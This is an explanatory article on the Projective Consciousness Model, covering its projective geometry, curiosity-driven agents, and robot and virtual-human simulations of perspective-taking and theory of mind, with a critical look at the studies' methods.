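Projective geometry is the mathematics of such pictures. It adds points at infinity, where parallel lines meet, to ordinary space and treats them like any other points. To calculate with them, it uses four coordinates instead of three. The point (x, y, z) becomes (x, y, z, 1), and any nonzero multiple of this, such as (2x, 2y, 2z, 2), represents the same point. A projective transformation multiplies these four numbers by a 4×4 matrix that has an inverse. Dividing the first three resulting numbers by the fourth gives ordinary coordinates, unless the fourth is zero, in which case the point is at infinity. The PCM's matrix has 1s on the main diagonal, c in the third place of the bottom row, and 0s everywhere else.

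The matrix turns (x, y, z, 1) into (x, y, z, cz + 1), and dividing the first three coordinates by the last gives the formula above. If c were 0, the matrix would leave every point unchanged, and the agent would have an ordinary Euclidean view.

A 4×4 matrix has sixteen entries, so there are a great many other projective transformations. Rudrauf and colleagues rule them out with four conditions.

| Condition | Effect on the matrix |
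|---|---|
| The viewer stays at the origin | The top three entries of the last column are 0 |
| The up, right and forward axes stay where they are | The first three rows have nothing else off the diagonal |
| No point ahead of the viewer goes to infinity | The divisor cannot depend on x or y, and cannot reach 0 as z grows |
| Things next to the viewer keep their size and shape | The diagonal entries are all equal |

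Multiplying the whole matrix by a nonzero number doesn't change the transformation, because the division cancels that number, so the diagonal entries can all be set to 1. Only c is left to choose.

The condition about infinity can hold only because the agent represents just the half of space in front of it. With c = 0.1, the divisor is zero ten metres behind A, so the transformation would send everything at that depth to infinity.

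The PCM is also a theory of consciousness, so the conditions describe how space seems to someone in the middle of it. *A mathematical model of embodied consciousness* (Rudrauf and colleagues, 2017) introduced the PCM with the hypothesis that our conscious experience of space has a projective structure. Rudrauf and colleagues have since used it to explain why the Moon looks larger near the horizon than high in the sky. *The Projective Consciousness Model* (Rudrauf, Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues, 2023) reviews a virtual-reality experiment in which people adjusted one moon until it matched others at various heights. The Moon's apparent area fell with height only when there was scenery around it, and the PCM fitted the results better than a straight line did.

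The same researchers say that they do not take their artificial agents to be conscious. The geometry would work just as well if the theory were wrong about the structure of human experience. Graphics software, for example, uses matrices of the same kind to draw a scene from a camera's position.

### The view from B

Agent A computes its own view, φ∘L_A, by changing from the shared map to its own frame (L_A) and then applying the projective step φ. To get agent B's view, A computes φ∘L_B instead. The only new inputs are B's position and the direction B faces, and both are on A's map.

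A cannot predict what B will do from B's view alone, so each agent also records how much it likes every object and every other agent, on a scale from 0 to 1, and how much it thinks the others like them. In an example from Rudrauf and colleagues, Sally likes a marble at 0.9 and thinks that Anne likes it at 0.6. To simulate Anne, Sally computes the view from Anne's position and evaluates it with 0.6 instead of her own 0.9. She otherwise reuses the procedure she applies to herself, as Hurley required of a simulation.

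Like other PCM agents, Sally gets the 0.6 by starting with an assumption and revising it when she sees emotion. If Anne faces the marble and looks pleased, Sally raises the preference she attributes to Anne. The size of the increase depends on how well Sally can see Anne and how well Anne can see the marble. Sally multiplies these two certainties, so if each is 0.5, she makes a quarter of the full revision. This rule is programmed in rather than learned. It works because the agents always show the emotion they have. In Saxe's terms the agents look like hybrids, since a small piece of theory about what a smile means supplies an input to the simulation.

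The projective step divides x, y and z by the same positive number, so it moves each point towards the viewer without changing the point's direction from the viewer. It also keeps nearer points nearer than farther ones. The change of frame alone therefore determines whether a crate hides the ball from B, whether the ball is on B's left, and whether a numeral on the ground looks like a 6 or a 9 to B. The value of c affects only how large and how deep things look.

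In their 2023 review, Rudrauf and colleagues connect the geometry to both levels of perspective-taking. They suggest that an agent could make level-1 judgements almost immediately, because projective transformations preserve the relations between points and lines, including lines of sight. Level 2 corresponds to explicitly carrying out a transformation. They rely mostly on level 2 in their simulations of theory of mind and leave the level-1 mechanism for later work.

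The match with human level-2 judgements is incomplete, however. People take longer as the angle between the viewpoints grows, but multiplying by a matrix takes the same number of operations at any angle. To reproduce the delay, a model would have to turn the viewpoint gradually or add processing time for large turns.

Every projective transformation has an inverse, so A can convert B's view back into its own without losing information. Because the conversion also adds no information, A needs more than a change of frame to represent a false belief.

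### How apparent size becomes a motive

PCM agents prefer that things they like look big and things they dislike look small. The idea comes from research on fear by Teghtsoonian and Frost, who found that people's reported fear of something threatening, such as a snake, is roughly inversely proportional to its distance. Apparent size in the PCM follows nearly the same law once cz is much larger than 1, but differs at close range. With c = 0.1, increasing an object's distance from 10 metres to 20 reduces its apparent size from 1/2 to 1/3, whereas an inverse law would halve it.

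Rudrauf and colleagues propose that apparent size, not estimated distance, drives the feeling. They also extend the idea from feared things to liked ones, a hypothesis they say still needs testing.

An agent's *perceived value* of an object, μ, is a weighted average of its preference for the object, p, and a neutral preference, q, which stands for empty space:

μ = wp + (1 − w)q

The weight w is the fourth root of the object's share of the agent's field of view, multiplied by an attention factor. The share is measured by volume after the projective transformation. The attention factor is 1 at the centre of the view and falls towards the edges.

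Rudrauf and colleagues chose the fourth root to recover the roughly inverse law from the fear experiment, because volume falls much more steeply with distance. An object's volume in the picture is 1/16 of its real volume at 10 metres and 1/625 at 40 metres. Taking the fourth root gives 1/2 and 1/5, the same factors as for lengths across the line of sight. As a side effect, the result grows more slowly than an object's length. Doubling a cube's edges multiplies its volume by eight, but the fourth root of eight is only about 1.7.

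Suppose an object would fill a sixteenth of the field of view at full size, and ignore attention. From 10 metres, it fills 1/16 of that sixteenth, or 1/256, whose fourth root is 1/4. From 40 metres, it fills 1/10,000, whose fourth root is 1/10. With a neutral preference of 0.5, the perceived values are as follows.

| | Likes the object (p = 0.9) | Dislikes the object (p = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| From 10 metres | 0.60 | 0.40 |
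| From 40 metres | 0.54 | 0.46 |

An agent that likes the object gains by approaching, and an agent that dislikes it gains by backing away. A can calculate B's gain in the same way. If A thinks B likes the object, A will expect B to approach it, even if A dislikes it.

Agents also prefer to see things clearly. Their *sensory uncertainty* about an object, σ, is

σ = 1 − 2e^(−κε) / ω

where ω is the distance to the object, ε measures how far it lies from the centre of the view, and κ sets how quickly the agent's acuity falls off to the side. For an object straight ahead, the uncertainty is 0.8 at a distance of 10 and 0.95 at 40. An object behind the agent's shoulder is more uncertain than one at the same distance in front. Closer than two units the formula would give a negative uncertainty, so a program has to cap it there.

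This formula uses plain distance and does not contain c. In these agents, projection affects how much an object attracts or repels, but not how uncertain the agent is about it.

### What the papers call free energy

An agent has to combine value and uncertainty into one score before it can compare moves. Rudrauf and colleagues represent its situation by a bell curve over possible values from 0 to 1, centred on μ and with a spread set by σ. They represent the ideal situation by another curve, P, which is narrow and sits near 1. The same ideal serves for every agent. The score is the Kullback-Leibler divergence of the agent's curve, Q, from the ideal:

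D(Q‖P) = ∫ Q(λ) ln [Q(λ) / P(λ)] dλ

It is zero if the curves coincide and grows as they part.

The formula simplifies if we ignore the fact that the curves stop at 0 and 1. For ordinary bell curves with means m and m₀ and standard deviations s and s₀, the divergence is

ln(s₀/s) + [s² + (m − m₀)²] / (2s₀²) − 1/2

An agent can lower this divergence by bringing the mean closer to the ideal or, as long as its curve is wider than the ideal one, by narrowing the curve. It does both when it walks towards something it likes. Walking towards something it dislikes lowers the mean but also reduces the uncertainty, so the parameters determine whether curiosity outweighs dislike. When there are several objects, the agent averages the divergences, and it can include other agents' scores in the average.

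The papers call this score free energy, after the neuroscientist Karl Friston's free-energy principle. Rudrauf and colleagues admit this is an "abuse" of the term, though a mild one. Free energy in the technical sense equals the divergence minus a constant that does not depend on Q, so the same Q minimizes both.

Friston co-wrote the 2017 paper, but the agents depart from his principle in what they infer and aim for. In his scheme, an agent holds probabilities over the hidden causes of its sensations, approximates what Bayes' rule would give, and acts to make its sensations less surprising. The PCM agents use the fixed rule about expressed emotion to revise the preferences they attribute to others, rather than inferring hidden causes in this way. They then look for moves that bring them closer to a fixed ideal of high value and low uncertainty, which is more like ordinary reward-seeking than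 maintaining a steady state.

The 2023 review describes the agents in the more common terms of partially observable Markov decision processes. These model an agent that cannot see the full state of its surroundings, assigns probabilities to the possible states, and chooses actions for their expected reward. The review also acknowledges that the simulations have sometimes needed ad hoc solutions, and that no single implementation yet combines all the parts.

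### Whether the projective step makes a difference

A simpler rule could replace the projective step in the agents described so far. A programmer could leave the map Euclidean, multiply each preference by a factor that falls with distance as 1/(cz + 1), and get the same choices. The geometry gives a reason for the factor, but showing that a change in geometry changes what an agent does would take a different kind of experiment.

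Sergeant-Perthuis, Ruet and colleagues (2025), in *Action of the Euclidean versus projective group on an agent's internal space*, ran such an experiment with two versions of an agent, one with a Euclidean internal space and the other with a projective one. The agent is looking for an object whose position it does not know exactly. It has no preferences and chooses its moves only for what it expects to learn.

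Both versions have a group-structured world model. In mathematics, a group is a set of transformations in which doing any two in a row amounts to another member of the set, one member changes nothing, and every member has an inverse. Changes of viewpoint behave like this. Stepping forward and then turning left amounts to a single change of view, standing still changes nothing, and walking back undoes the walk. In the model, the agent always stays at the origin of its internal space. When it moves, it applies a member of the group to that space, so that everything else moves around it. The Euclidean version uses shifts and rotations. The projective version uses the projective transformation that converts its old projected view into the new one.

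Researchers outside the PCM use the same structure. *World Models as Group Actions* (2026) turns the defining properties of a group into tests for AI models that generate video of what an agent would see as it moves. For instance, the model should end in the same state after two different routes that add up to the same movement. *Learning Abstract World Models with a Group-Structured Latent Space* (2025) builds the structure into a representation that a model learns from experience. If repeating one action takes an agent through a cycle of states, the representation can place those states at equal intervals around a circle, so that the action becomes a rotation. Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues specify their groups by hand, although they hope to use deep learning later.

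The agent scores each possible move by its *epistemic value*, which is how much the agent expects to learn from it. It imagines making the move, considers the observations it might then get, and calculates how much each would change its beliefs about where the object is. The size of each change is again a Kullback-Leibler divergence, here between the beliefs after the observation and the beliefs before it. The epistemic value is the average of these changes over the possible observations, which equals the mutual information between the object's position and what the agent observes. Looking only one move ahead, the agent makes the move with the highest epistemic value, takes a real observation, revises its beliefs by Bayes' rule and starts again.

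For a bell-shaped belief in one dimension, epistemic value has a simple form:

½ ln(1 + s²/ε²)

Here s is the spread of the belief and ε is the blur of the agent's sensor, both in internal coordinates. If the blur is 0.1, the object is 40 metres away, and the belief has a spread of 0.2 across the line of sight, the epistemic value is about 0.80. With c = 0.1, lengths across the line of sight shrink to 1/5 at 40 metres but only to 1/2 at 10 metres. So when the agent imagines standing 10 metres away, the same uncertainty has a spread of 0.5. The blur is still 0.1, and the epistemic value rises to about 1.63. In a Euclidean space the spread would be 0.2 from either place, and the agent would expect to learn the same amount from both.

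Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues prove a general version of this. They assume that the agent can always stay still. For the projective case, they also assume that it has finitely many moves, always faces the object and has a small enough blur. The projective agent then chooses moves that bring it closer to the object. For the Euclidean agent, every move has the same epistemic value, so staying still is as good as any other move.

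Their simulations agreed with the proof. The agent started two units from the object and could step in any of eight directions or stay idle, for 20 rounds. It approached the object when it used a projective space but never moved when it used a Euclidean one, because the researchers had it stay idle whenever the differences between moves were no larger than numerical error. They also tested object positions across a 20-by-20 grid. On average, the projective agent expected to learn most by stepping straight towards the object, and less the further its step turned from that direction. The Euclidean agent expected to learn the same amount whichever direction it stepped.

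A Euclidean agent has a reason to look around if it cannot see everything at once. *Influence of the geometry of the feature space on curiosity based exploration* (Sergeant-Perthuis, Ruet and colleagues, 2023), an earlier workshop paper, predicted that an agent with limited sight would look around until the object came into view and then stop. The 2025 simulations tested this with two objects and a field of view too narrow to see both at once. The Euclidean agent kept turning from one object to the other, more often than any projective agent, and never stepped towards either.

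The projective agents both turned and walked. Each observation left less to learn about the object in view, which made the other one more attractive, but moving closer magnified the remaining uncertainty. A larger c made an agent more likely to keep going towards the object it was facing. A sharper sensor made an agent learn faster and so switch objects more often. Some switching helped agents reach more objects within 40 steps, but the agents that switched most turned away from objects before reaching them. Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues compare this range of behaviour to attention that varies from erratic to fixed.

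### What the result rests on

The whole contrast depends on the assumption that the sensor's blur has a fixed size in the agent's internal coordinates. For a projective agent, the same internal blur covers more physical space when an object is farther away. With c = 0.1, a blur of 0.1 internal units corresponds to about half a metre across the line of sight and 2.5 metres in depth for an object 40 metres away. At 10 metres, it corresponds to about 20 centimetres across and 40 centimetres in depth. The projective agent therefore senses an object more accurately as it gets closer, while the Euclidean agent's sensor is accurate to 10 centimetres at any distance, so that agent has no reason to move closer.

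The geometry produces curiosity only in combination with a fixed internal resolution, because mutual information does not change when the same invertible transformation is applied to both positions and observations. A Euclidean agent would therefore also approach the object if its blur grew with distance in the way just described, and a projective agent would stay put if its blur were constant in metres.

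One argument for that combination is that an agent with limited memory might well store its surroundings at a fixed resolution, and a projective space would then give nearby things more of the available detail. Real cameras and eyes also resolve distant things less well. But on this reading, the study shows that an agent has reason to approach things when its information is coarser at a distance, and a projective space is one way to build in that coarseness. Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues say they would like to try other groups and more realistic sensors, which would show how much of the effect is specific to projection.

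### Searching alone and understanding others

This study has only one agent, and the object it looks for has no viewpoint, desires or beliefs. The result is still relevant to simulation because it gives one robot, A, a way to predict another, B. If B works the same way, A can compute B's view, find the moves from which B would learn most, and expect B to approach whatever B is unsure about, without needing a rule about curious robots.

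To make that prediction, though, A needs to know what B is unsure about. The searching agent uses its own beliefs and corrects them with each look, but A may know exactly where the ball is while B has only a rough idea. If A projects its own precise belief into B's frame without separately adding B's ignorance, the result is a precise belief as seen from 40 metres, and A will wrongly conclude that B has little left to learn.

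*SpatialToM* (2026), a benchmark that tests how AI models reason about other agents in physical space, makes a similar division. In its perception tier, a model picks out the view that another agent would have, or expresses positions in that agent's frame. The benchmark treats these abilities as the basis for attributing beliefs and predicting actions, which it also tests. In one task, the model gets a series of images in order and has to find the object that the other agent never saw, which requires combining what was visible at each moment.

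One could test the projective step directly in social settings by having A predict B's moves with c = 0.1 and again with c = 0, then comparing both predictions with what B does. If B is a PCM agent with the same c as A, the projective prediction has an advantage because A is running a copy of B, so predicting a person's moves would be a more informative test.

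## Simulated robots that exploit a rival's false belief

A PCM agent can compute another agent's view, score it, and use the score to decide where to go. In *The role of consciousness in biological cybernetics* (2020), Rudrauf, Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues simulated two small robots on a floor with two cubes. In one of their four experiments, a robot went to its preferred cube only when its rival was mistaken about where that cube was. They revised the paper in 2021 and published it in a journal in 2022 as *Modeling the subjective perspective of consciousness*.

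They describe the 2020 work as a proof of concept, and a later agent joins the PCM to a language model. *Belief Without Behavior* (Yan, Sergeant-Perthuis and Rudrauf, 2026) uses that agent as the reference system in a task where one agent guides or misleads another about which of two boxes holds a reward. The 2020 robots have no language. They move, turn and show emotions, and they choose every move by the same procedure.

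### How a robot chooses its next move

Each robot starts by updating what it thinks the other one likes. The other robot shows an emotion, v, between −1 (very negative) and 1 (very positive). The observer uses it to revise the preference, p, that it attributes to the other:

new p = p + k [1 / (1 + e^(−25v³)) − p]

The first term in the brackets is the preference the emotion suggests. The factor k, the product of the observer's certainty about the other robot and that robot's certainty about the object, sets how far p moves towards the suggested value. Because v is cubed, faint expressions have little effect. An emotion of 0.2 suggests a preference of about 0.55, barely above neutral, whereas an emotion of 0.5 suggests 0.96. If the observer assumes that the other robot is neutral about a cube, and k is 1/4, an emotion of 0.5 raises p from 0.5 to 0.61. The expression doesn't identify its cause,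 so the observer relies on orientation and makes the largest revisions for things the other robot is close to and facing.

Next, the robot scores the view from its own position and the view from the other's, averaging the divergences from the ideal within each view. With two robots and two cubes, each average covers three things: the other robot and both cubes. Finally, it combines the two averages into a single cost for a possible move, m:

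C(m) = I₁D₁(m) + I₂D₂(m)

D₁ is the average for the planning robot, which Rudrauf and colleagues call the subject, and D₂ is the average that the subject computes for the other robot. With more agents, the sum has a term for each. I₁ and I₂ are *influence weights*. Only their ratio matters, because doubling both doubles the sum for every move and so doesn't change which move has the lowest sum. If I₂ is zero, the subject ignores how the other robot feels. If I₂ is large, the subject may give up something it likes to avoid displeasing the other, as a person might with an authority figure.

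A second set of influence weights acts on preferences instead of moves. Through these weights, a robot gradually adopts the preferences it attributes to another, as a person may come to like something because someone they admire likes it. The researchers set both kinds of weight before a simulation starts, and the robots never change them.

The program plans by building a tree of possible futures. It tries each action open to the subject, such as stepping, turning or staying put. It also predicts the other robot's action by simulating that robot with the preferences and beliefs the subject attributes to it, and selecting the move with the lowest cost for that robot. From each resulting state it tries every action again, until it reaches the planning depth. The subject then makes the first move of the branch with the lowest average cost, with ties broken at random.

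The simulated robot in this tree is simpler than the subject, because it can consider how others feel at the moment but doesn't predict their moves or plan more than one step. Rudrauf and colleagues call the subject's reasoning second-order because the subject represents the other robot as considering how others feel. Attributing a false belief about a cube requires only first-order reasoning.

After both robots have moved, each compares its predictions with what it can see. If one expected the other to advance but sees that it stood still, it corrects its beliefs. But a robot keeps its old belief about anything that changes out of its sight.

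### Two cubes that look alike

The false-belief experiment is a nonverbal version of the Sally-Anne task. The rival plays Sally, and the subject plays the child being tested, except that it has to act on its prediction instead of answering a question. Both robots like one cube and are neutral about the other. The subject also dislikes the rival and believes the dislike is mutual.

| Preference for | Subject's own | Attributed to the rival by the subject | Rival's own |
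|---|---|---|---|
| The other robot | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| The preferred cube | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| The second cube | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Because 0.5 is neutral, the subject is wrong about the rival's dislike. The experiment therefore contains two false beliefs, but it tests only the one about the cube.

In the first phase, the rival heads for the preferred cube. The subject predicts this and keeps away, because it also predicts that the rival would be displeased to find the subject there. After 30 of the 70 rounds, the researchers swap the cubes and return both robots to their starting places. In the true-belief condition, both robots watch the swap. In the false-belief condition, the researchers turn the rival round just before the swap so that it cannot see the cubes. The subject sees the swap and sees that the rival is facing away.

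The cubes look the same, so the robots can tell them apart only by location. If one had been red and the other blue, the rival would have noticed the change as soon as it turned back. Instead, it goes to where its preferred cube used to be. The subject expects this and approaches the cube's actual location.

Rudrauf and colleagues ran each condition 100 times, using the same set of starting positions for both. They measured where the subject ended up by averaging over rounds 60 to 70.

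| Subject's state at the end | With a well-informed rival, compared with a mistaken one | *t* | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from the preferred cube | Greater | 53.77 | 7.6 |
| How directly it faces that cube | Less | −59.10 | 8.4 |
| Emotion it expresses | More negative | −65.08 | 9.2 |
| Cost ("free energy") | Higher | 5.39 | 0.8 |

The last column is calculated from the *t*-values. For two groups of 100 runs, the difference between the groups, measured in standard deviations, is *t* multiplied by √(2/100). The subject's cost differed much less than its behaviour, probably in part because a subject that could not comfortably approach the cube still lowered its cost by moving away from the rival.

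### What the t-values measure

A *t*-value is the difference between two averages divided by the standard error of that difference. The standard error shrinks as the number of runs grows, so researchers can make *t* as large as they like by running a simulation more times. The same difference in distance would have given Rudrauf and colleagues a *t* of about 17 with ten runs per condition and about 170 with 1,000.

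White, Rassweiler and colleagues, in *Ecologists should not use statistical significance tests to interpret simulation model results*, give this as one of two reasons for not using such tests on simulations. They describe a model of rocky reefs, run about 24,000 times, in which changing the formula for how lobsters feed had a highly significant effect but made little difference to the reef. Their other reason is that a significance test checks for any difference between the conditions, and the programmer already knows there is one because they put it there. They recommend reporting the size of the difference.

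In the cube experiment, the conditions differ by 7.6 standard deviations. This leaves almost no overlap, so the subject must have stayed away in nearly every run with a well-informed rival and approached in nearly every run with a mistaken one. Within a condition, the runs differed only in the robots' starting positions and in how the program broke ties, so the large *t*-values show that the program behaves consistently wherever the robots start. They are not evidence about how minds work, because the experiment compared two settings of a program, without any people or animals.

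Rudrauf and colleagues largely agree about the tests. They say the differences were so strong that "it was obvious that they would be significant".

### What made the subject change course

The projective transformation works the same way in both conditions. The difference in behaviour depends on two other parts of the program, a record of what the rival believes and a weight on what the rival feels.

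Suppose the preferred cube starts on the left. After the swap, the subject changes its own record to "right". It also updates the location it attributes to the rival, but only if the rival was watching. If the rival was facing away, that location stays "left", so the simulated rival heads left. Changing viewpoint alone could not produce this prediction, because the subject's own map has the preferred cube on the right.

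The published cost function does not include this second entry. It evaluates every agent's view with a single set of positions, X, so by the equations alone the subject would simulate the rival with the cubes where they really are. The program instead stores the false belief in its data. According to the appendix, each agent's state includes its own beliefs about where things are and, separately, the beliefs it attributes to others. Rudrauf and colleagues explain in words, not in an equation, that the subject does not update the rival's entry because it saw that the rival missed the swap.

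The subject uses the record to predict where the rival will go, and the influence weights determine whether that prediction affects its choice of move. In this experiment, the subject gives the rival's anticipated displeasure (D₂) six times the weight of its own (D₁), so the penalty for a move is D₁ + 6D₂.

Invented figures can show how this weight affects the subject's choice. Suppose that going to the preferred cube while the rival is there would lower the subject's own average by 0.2 and raise the rival's by 0.1. The cost changes by −0.2 + 6 × 0.1 = 0.4, so the subject stays away. If the rival is at the other cube, going might lower the subject's average by 0.3 and raise the rival's by only 0.02. The cost then changes by −0.3 + 6 × 0.02 = −0.18, so the subject goes. With equal weights, the changes would be −0.1 and −0.28, so the subject would go in both cases and its correct record of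 the rival's false belief wouldn't affect where it went. The experiment uses only the six-to-one ratio, so it doesn't show how heavy the weight has to be.

The weight also makes this an odd kind of competition. Neither robot can take the cube away or use it up, and both could stand next to it. The subject keeps its distance partly because it dislikes the rival, but mainly because it gives a lot of weight to the rival's supposed dislike of it. When it "exploits" the false belief, it goes where it expects to bother the rival least, and does nothing to create or prolong the rival's mistake.

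A simpler subject with the same preferences and weights might have ended up in the same places without predicting anything, just by reacting to the rival's current position. It would stay away from the preferred cube when a well-informed rival settled beside it, and go there when a mistaken rival settled beside the wrong cube. By rounds 60 to 70, the rival has had at least 30 rounds to show by its position where it thinks the cube is, so the subject no longer needs a record of the rival's belief.

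The last ten rounds therefore fail Dennett's test for tracking a belief. The first moves after the swap would be more informative, because the rival has not yet gone anywhere. It would also help to run the experiment with prediction turned off, or with a subject that wrongly updates the rival's entry. The program has a switch for prediction, which Rudrauf and colleagues use in another experiment but leave on in both conditions of this one.

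The experiment shows that a program can plan using two locations for one cube. It uses the rival's belief about the location to predict what the rival will do, and its own belief to choose its path. Gordon did not explain how a simulator keeps another's beliefs separate from its own, but this program does it simply by storing the two locations separately.

The task is easier than it could be because the rival can't discover its mistake. Unlike Sally, who finds an empty basket, the rival reaches a cube that looks just like the one it wants, so the subject doesn't have to plan for the rival correcting its false belief.

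### Obstacles, shared interests and imagined dislike

The other three experiments use the same robots and cubes but vary how far ahead a robot plans, whose preferences it adopts, and what it thinks others feel about it.

The first simulation involves no theory of mind. The subject faces a cube it dislikes, and a cube it likes stands farther away, behind the disliked one. Rudrauf and colleagues expected a robot that plans one move ahead to turn its back on the disliked cube, one that plans two moves ahead usually to run away, and one that plans three moves ahead to walk round the cube. The results went in that direction. As planning depth increased from 1 to 3, the subject ended up closer to the liked cube and facing it more directly. At depth 3, the value of its cost function rose as it passed the disliked cube and then fell, much as a robot may have to move away from its charger to get round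 a wall.

Rudrauf and colleagues ran the false-belief experiment only at a planning depth of 3. A subject that recorded the rival's belief perfectly but planned less far ahead might have failed to reach the cube, and this would have looked like a failure to understand the rival.

In the second experiment, each robot prefers a different cube. Without "theory of mind", the subject goes to its own favourite and stays there. With it, the subject turns to join the other robot in looking at that robot's favourite. Psychologists call this joint attention, which normally appears in a child's first year. Rudrauf and colleagues compare the condition without theory of mind to the restricted interests seen in autism.

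The theory-of-mind condition combines two changes. The subject predicts the other robot's moves, and it also partly adopts the other's preferences, with a weight of 0.075 against 1 for its own. If the program scales these weights to sum to one, the subject's preferences move about 7% of the way towards the other's in each round. The subject starts by valuing its own favourite at 0.9 and the other robot's at 0.3, and it assumes the other values them at 0.5 and 0.9. At that rate, if the assumed values stay the same, the subject comes to prefer the other robot's favourite after 13 rounds.

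Copying a preference might therefore be enough to bring both robots to the same cube, even if the subject predicts nothing. The subject also starts with the correct preferences for the other robot, so it doesn't have to infer them. The comparison cannot separate these abilities, so it is a weak basis for conclusions about autism. The measure of joint attention multiplies two scores for how directly each robot faces the cube, so two robots with their backs to it also get the maximum score.

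In the third experiment, the subject wrongly believes that the other robot dislikes it, when the other robot is neutral about it. Each robot likes a different one of the two cubes. Rudrauf and colleagues present the experiment, which has three conditions, as a toy model of social anxiety.

| Condition | What the subject does |
|---|---|
| The imagined dislike plays no part in its choices | Goes to its preferred cube |
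| It gives the imagined dislike a weight of 12.5 to 1 | Reaches the cube by a detour that avoids the other's direct view |
| It does so and always imagines the other robot facing it | Moves away and does not reach the cube |

Rudrauf and colleagues say that in the first condition the subject attributes no dislike, but their parameter table keeps the attributed preference at 0.15 throughout and sets the influence weight to zero instead. As in the cube swap, a belief about the rival affects behaviour only through the weight the researchers give it.

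The second and third conditions use the same attributed dislike and the same weight, and differ only in the direction the subject imagines the other robot to be facing. This is the clearest case in the four experiments of a viewpoint making a difference on its own. When the other robot faces away, the subject takes up little or none of the other robot's simulated view, so it can pass without causing much imagined displeasure. If the simulated view always points at the subject, there is nowhere nearby to hide.

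Avoidance may also help the mistaken belief persist. By staying away, the subject reduces both certainties that make up k, so it learns less about how the other robot really feels. Rudrauf and colleagues cite clinical work suggesting that people with social anxiety maintain their negative beliefs in a similar way.

### The limits of the robots, and their purpose

Rudrauf and colleagues call their planning method naive. It assumes the other robot will react to each of the subject's moves in one definite way, and it searches the tree of possible actions without concentrating on promising branches the way Monte Carlo tree search does.

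The first assumption matters for false beliefs because in real life an observer is often unsure what someone else noticed. The subject in the cube experiment either updates the rival's entry or leaves it alone. If it could assign a probability that the rival missed the swap, it could weigh the two outcomes. With the invented figures above, approaching changes the cost by −0.18 if the rival is mistaken and by 0.4 if it is not, so the subject should approach only if it is at least 69% sure that the rival missed the swap.

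In their 2023 review, Rudrauf and colleagues describe the model as an attempt to mimic the interactive partially observable Markov decision process, a framework in which an agent also assigns probabilities to what other agents believe. The 2020 paper likewise proposes using methods for games of imperfect information, where players cannot see everything their opponents know.

Another limit is that the influence weights are fixed. The subject can revise the dislike it attributes to the rival, but it cannot learn to give the rival's feelings less weight. That weight largely determines whether the subject approaches the cube, so by fixing it the researchers make an important part of the subject's social judgement.

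Rudrauf and colleagues used Cozmos, toy robots made by Anki with a camera, wheels and a small screen for a face. Printed markers that the cameras could recognize gave the robots a shared coordinate system. The program could control the robots live, but its exhaustive search was too slow at planning depths above 2, and the experiments needed a depth of 3. The researchers therefore ran the simulations first and had the Cozmos replay the movements and emotions. They say that the robots served "for illustration purposes only". The videos of the robots do not show that the method can cope with noisy cameras, slipping wheels or a rival that does something unexpected.

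Rudrauf and colleagues defend the model by saying that they wanted to find out whether a few principles about subjective perspective could produce a range of behaviours that psychologists already recognize, from walking round an obstacle to avoiding people. They were not trying to build the best planner, and they accept that other algorithms could produce the same behaviours. They prefer the PCM because every part has a psychological interpretation, so a researcher can change a robot's planning depth or its beliefs about others and see the effect.

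That is a reasonable purpose for a first model, and it answers the complaint that the search is inefficient, but not the complaint that the tests were easy to pass. Rudrauf and colleagues argue that if their principles had failed to produce these behaviours reliably, the theory "would have been automatically falsified". But they chose the preferences, weights and planning depths for each experiment, and they went through several versions of the program before publishing. They report that changes to the cost function and to the handling of emotion made little qualitative difference, but they didn't include those results, so this supports the model less strongly than it could have. Failure might have counted against the theory, but success is only weak evidence for it because they had so much freedom to adjust the model.

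Comparing the robots with people would be a harder test. Rudrauf and colleagues mention earlier work by Yoshida and others, who modelled players in a two-person board game as predicting each other to various depths, then compared the model's play with that of real players to study autism. The PCM robots produce movements, gaze and expressions that researchers could also measure in people, but in the 2020 paper Rudrauf and colleagues leave that comparison to future experiments.

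## Two virtual people choosing between vending machines

By the end of the cube experiment, the subject could see where its rival had gone, so it no longer needed to predict anything. In a follow-up, Rudrauf and colleagues had two agents choose where to go without seeing each other. They posted the work online in 2021 and published a longer version in 2023. The agents control virtual humans, animated figures that can smile, frown, turn pale and sweat.

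Two virtual people want coffee at a petrol station. They start on opposite sides of a small building with a vending machine at each end. Both machines are equally far away, but one sells better coffee. At first the two people can see each other through sliding doors. Then the doors close, and neither sees the other again unless they go to the same machine.

Each agent values the good machine at 0.6, the ordinary one at 0.55 and the other agent at 0.01, on a scale where 0.5 is neutral. Each correctly attributes the same values to the other. From most to least preferred, an agent's options are therefore being alone at the good machine, being alone at the ordinary one, sharing the good one, and sharing the ordinary one.

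Although the weight on the other agent's feelings mattered a lot in the cube experiment, the researchers set it to zero here. An agent therefore avoids its rival only because it dislikes the rival, and its order of theory of mind matters only by changing where it expects the rival to be.

### Where each order leads

At order 0, an agent doesn't consider what its rival will do, and goes to the good machine.

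At order 1, the agent treats its rival as an order-0 agent and predicts that the rival will go to the good machine. The agent therefore goes to the ordinary one to avoid meeting the rival.

An order-2 agent can assume that its rival is at order 1. It then reasons that the rival expects to find it at the good machine and will go to the ordinary one, leaving the good machine free. It can also decide that its rival is at order 0, in which case it goes to the ordinary machine, as an order-1 agent would.

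When an order-2 subject outwits an order-1 rival, the rival is right about where the subject is going but wrongly thinks the subject hasn't considered what the rival will do. The subject benefits from this mistake about its reasoning, and neither agent is wrong about where the machines are.

The best choice alternates with each order of theory of mind, so two agents can fail to coordinate even if both reason well. Mu, Zeng and colleagues showed this with language-model agents in *Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination* (2026). In each round of the game, two agents pick A or B without communicating, and each scores five points if they pick differently and nothing if they pick the same. When each agent could see only its partner's previous choice, pairs whose orders differed by one always scored the maximum of 75 points. Pairs of equal order scored zero, as did pairs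 at orders 0 and 2.

### Two trials

An agent at order 0 and one at order 2 may both go to the good machine, so a single choice does not reveal which order an agent is using. Rudrauf and colleagues therefore ran each case twice. The rival keeps the same order in both trials, and an order-2 subject can use the first trial to correct its opinion of the rival. The design predicts these outcomes for the subject:

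| Subject | With an order-0 rival, who goes to the good machine | With an order-1 rival, who goes to the ordinary machine |
|---|---|---|
| Order 0 | Good machine twice, never alone | Good machine twice, alone |
| Order 1 | Ordinary machine twice, alone | Ordinary machine twice, never alone |
| Order 2, at first assumes the rival is at order 0 | Ordinary machine twice, alone | Meets the rival at the ordinary machine, then has the good one to itself |
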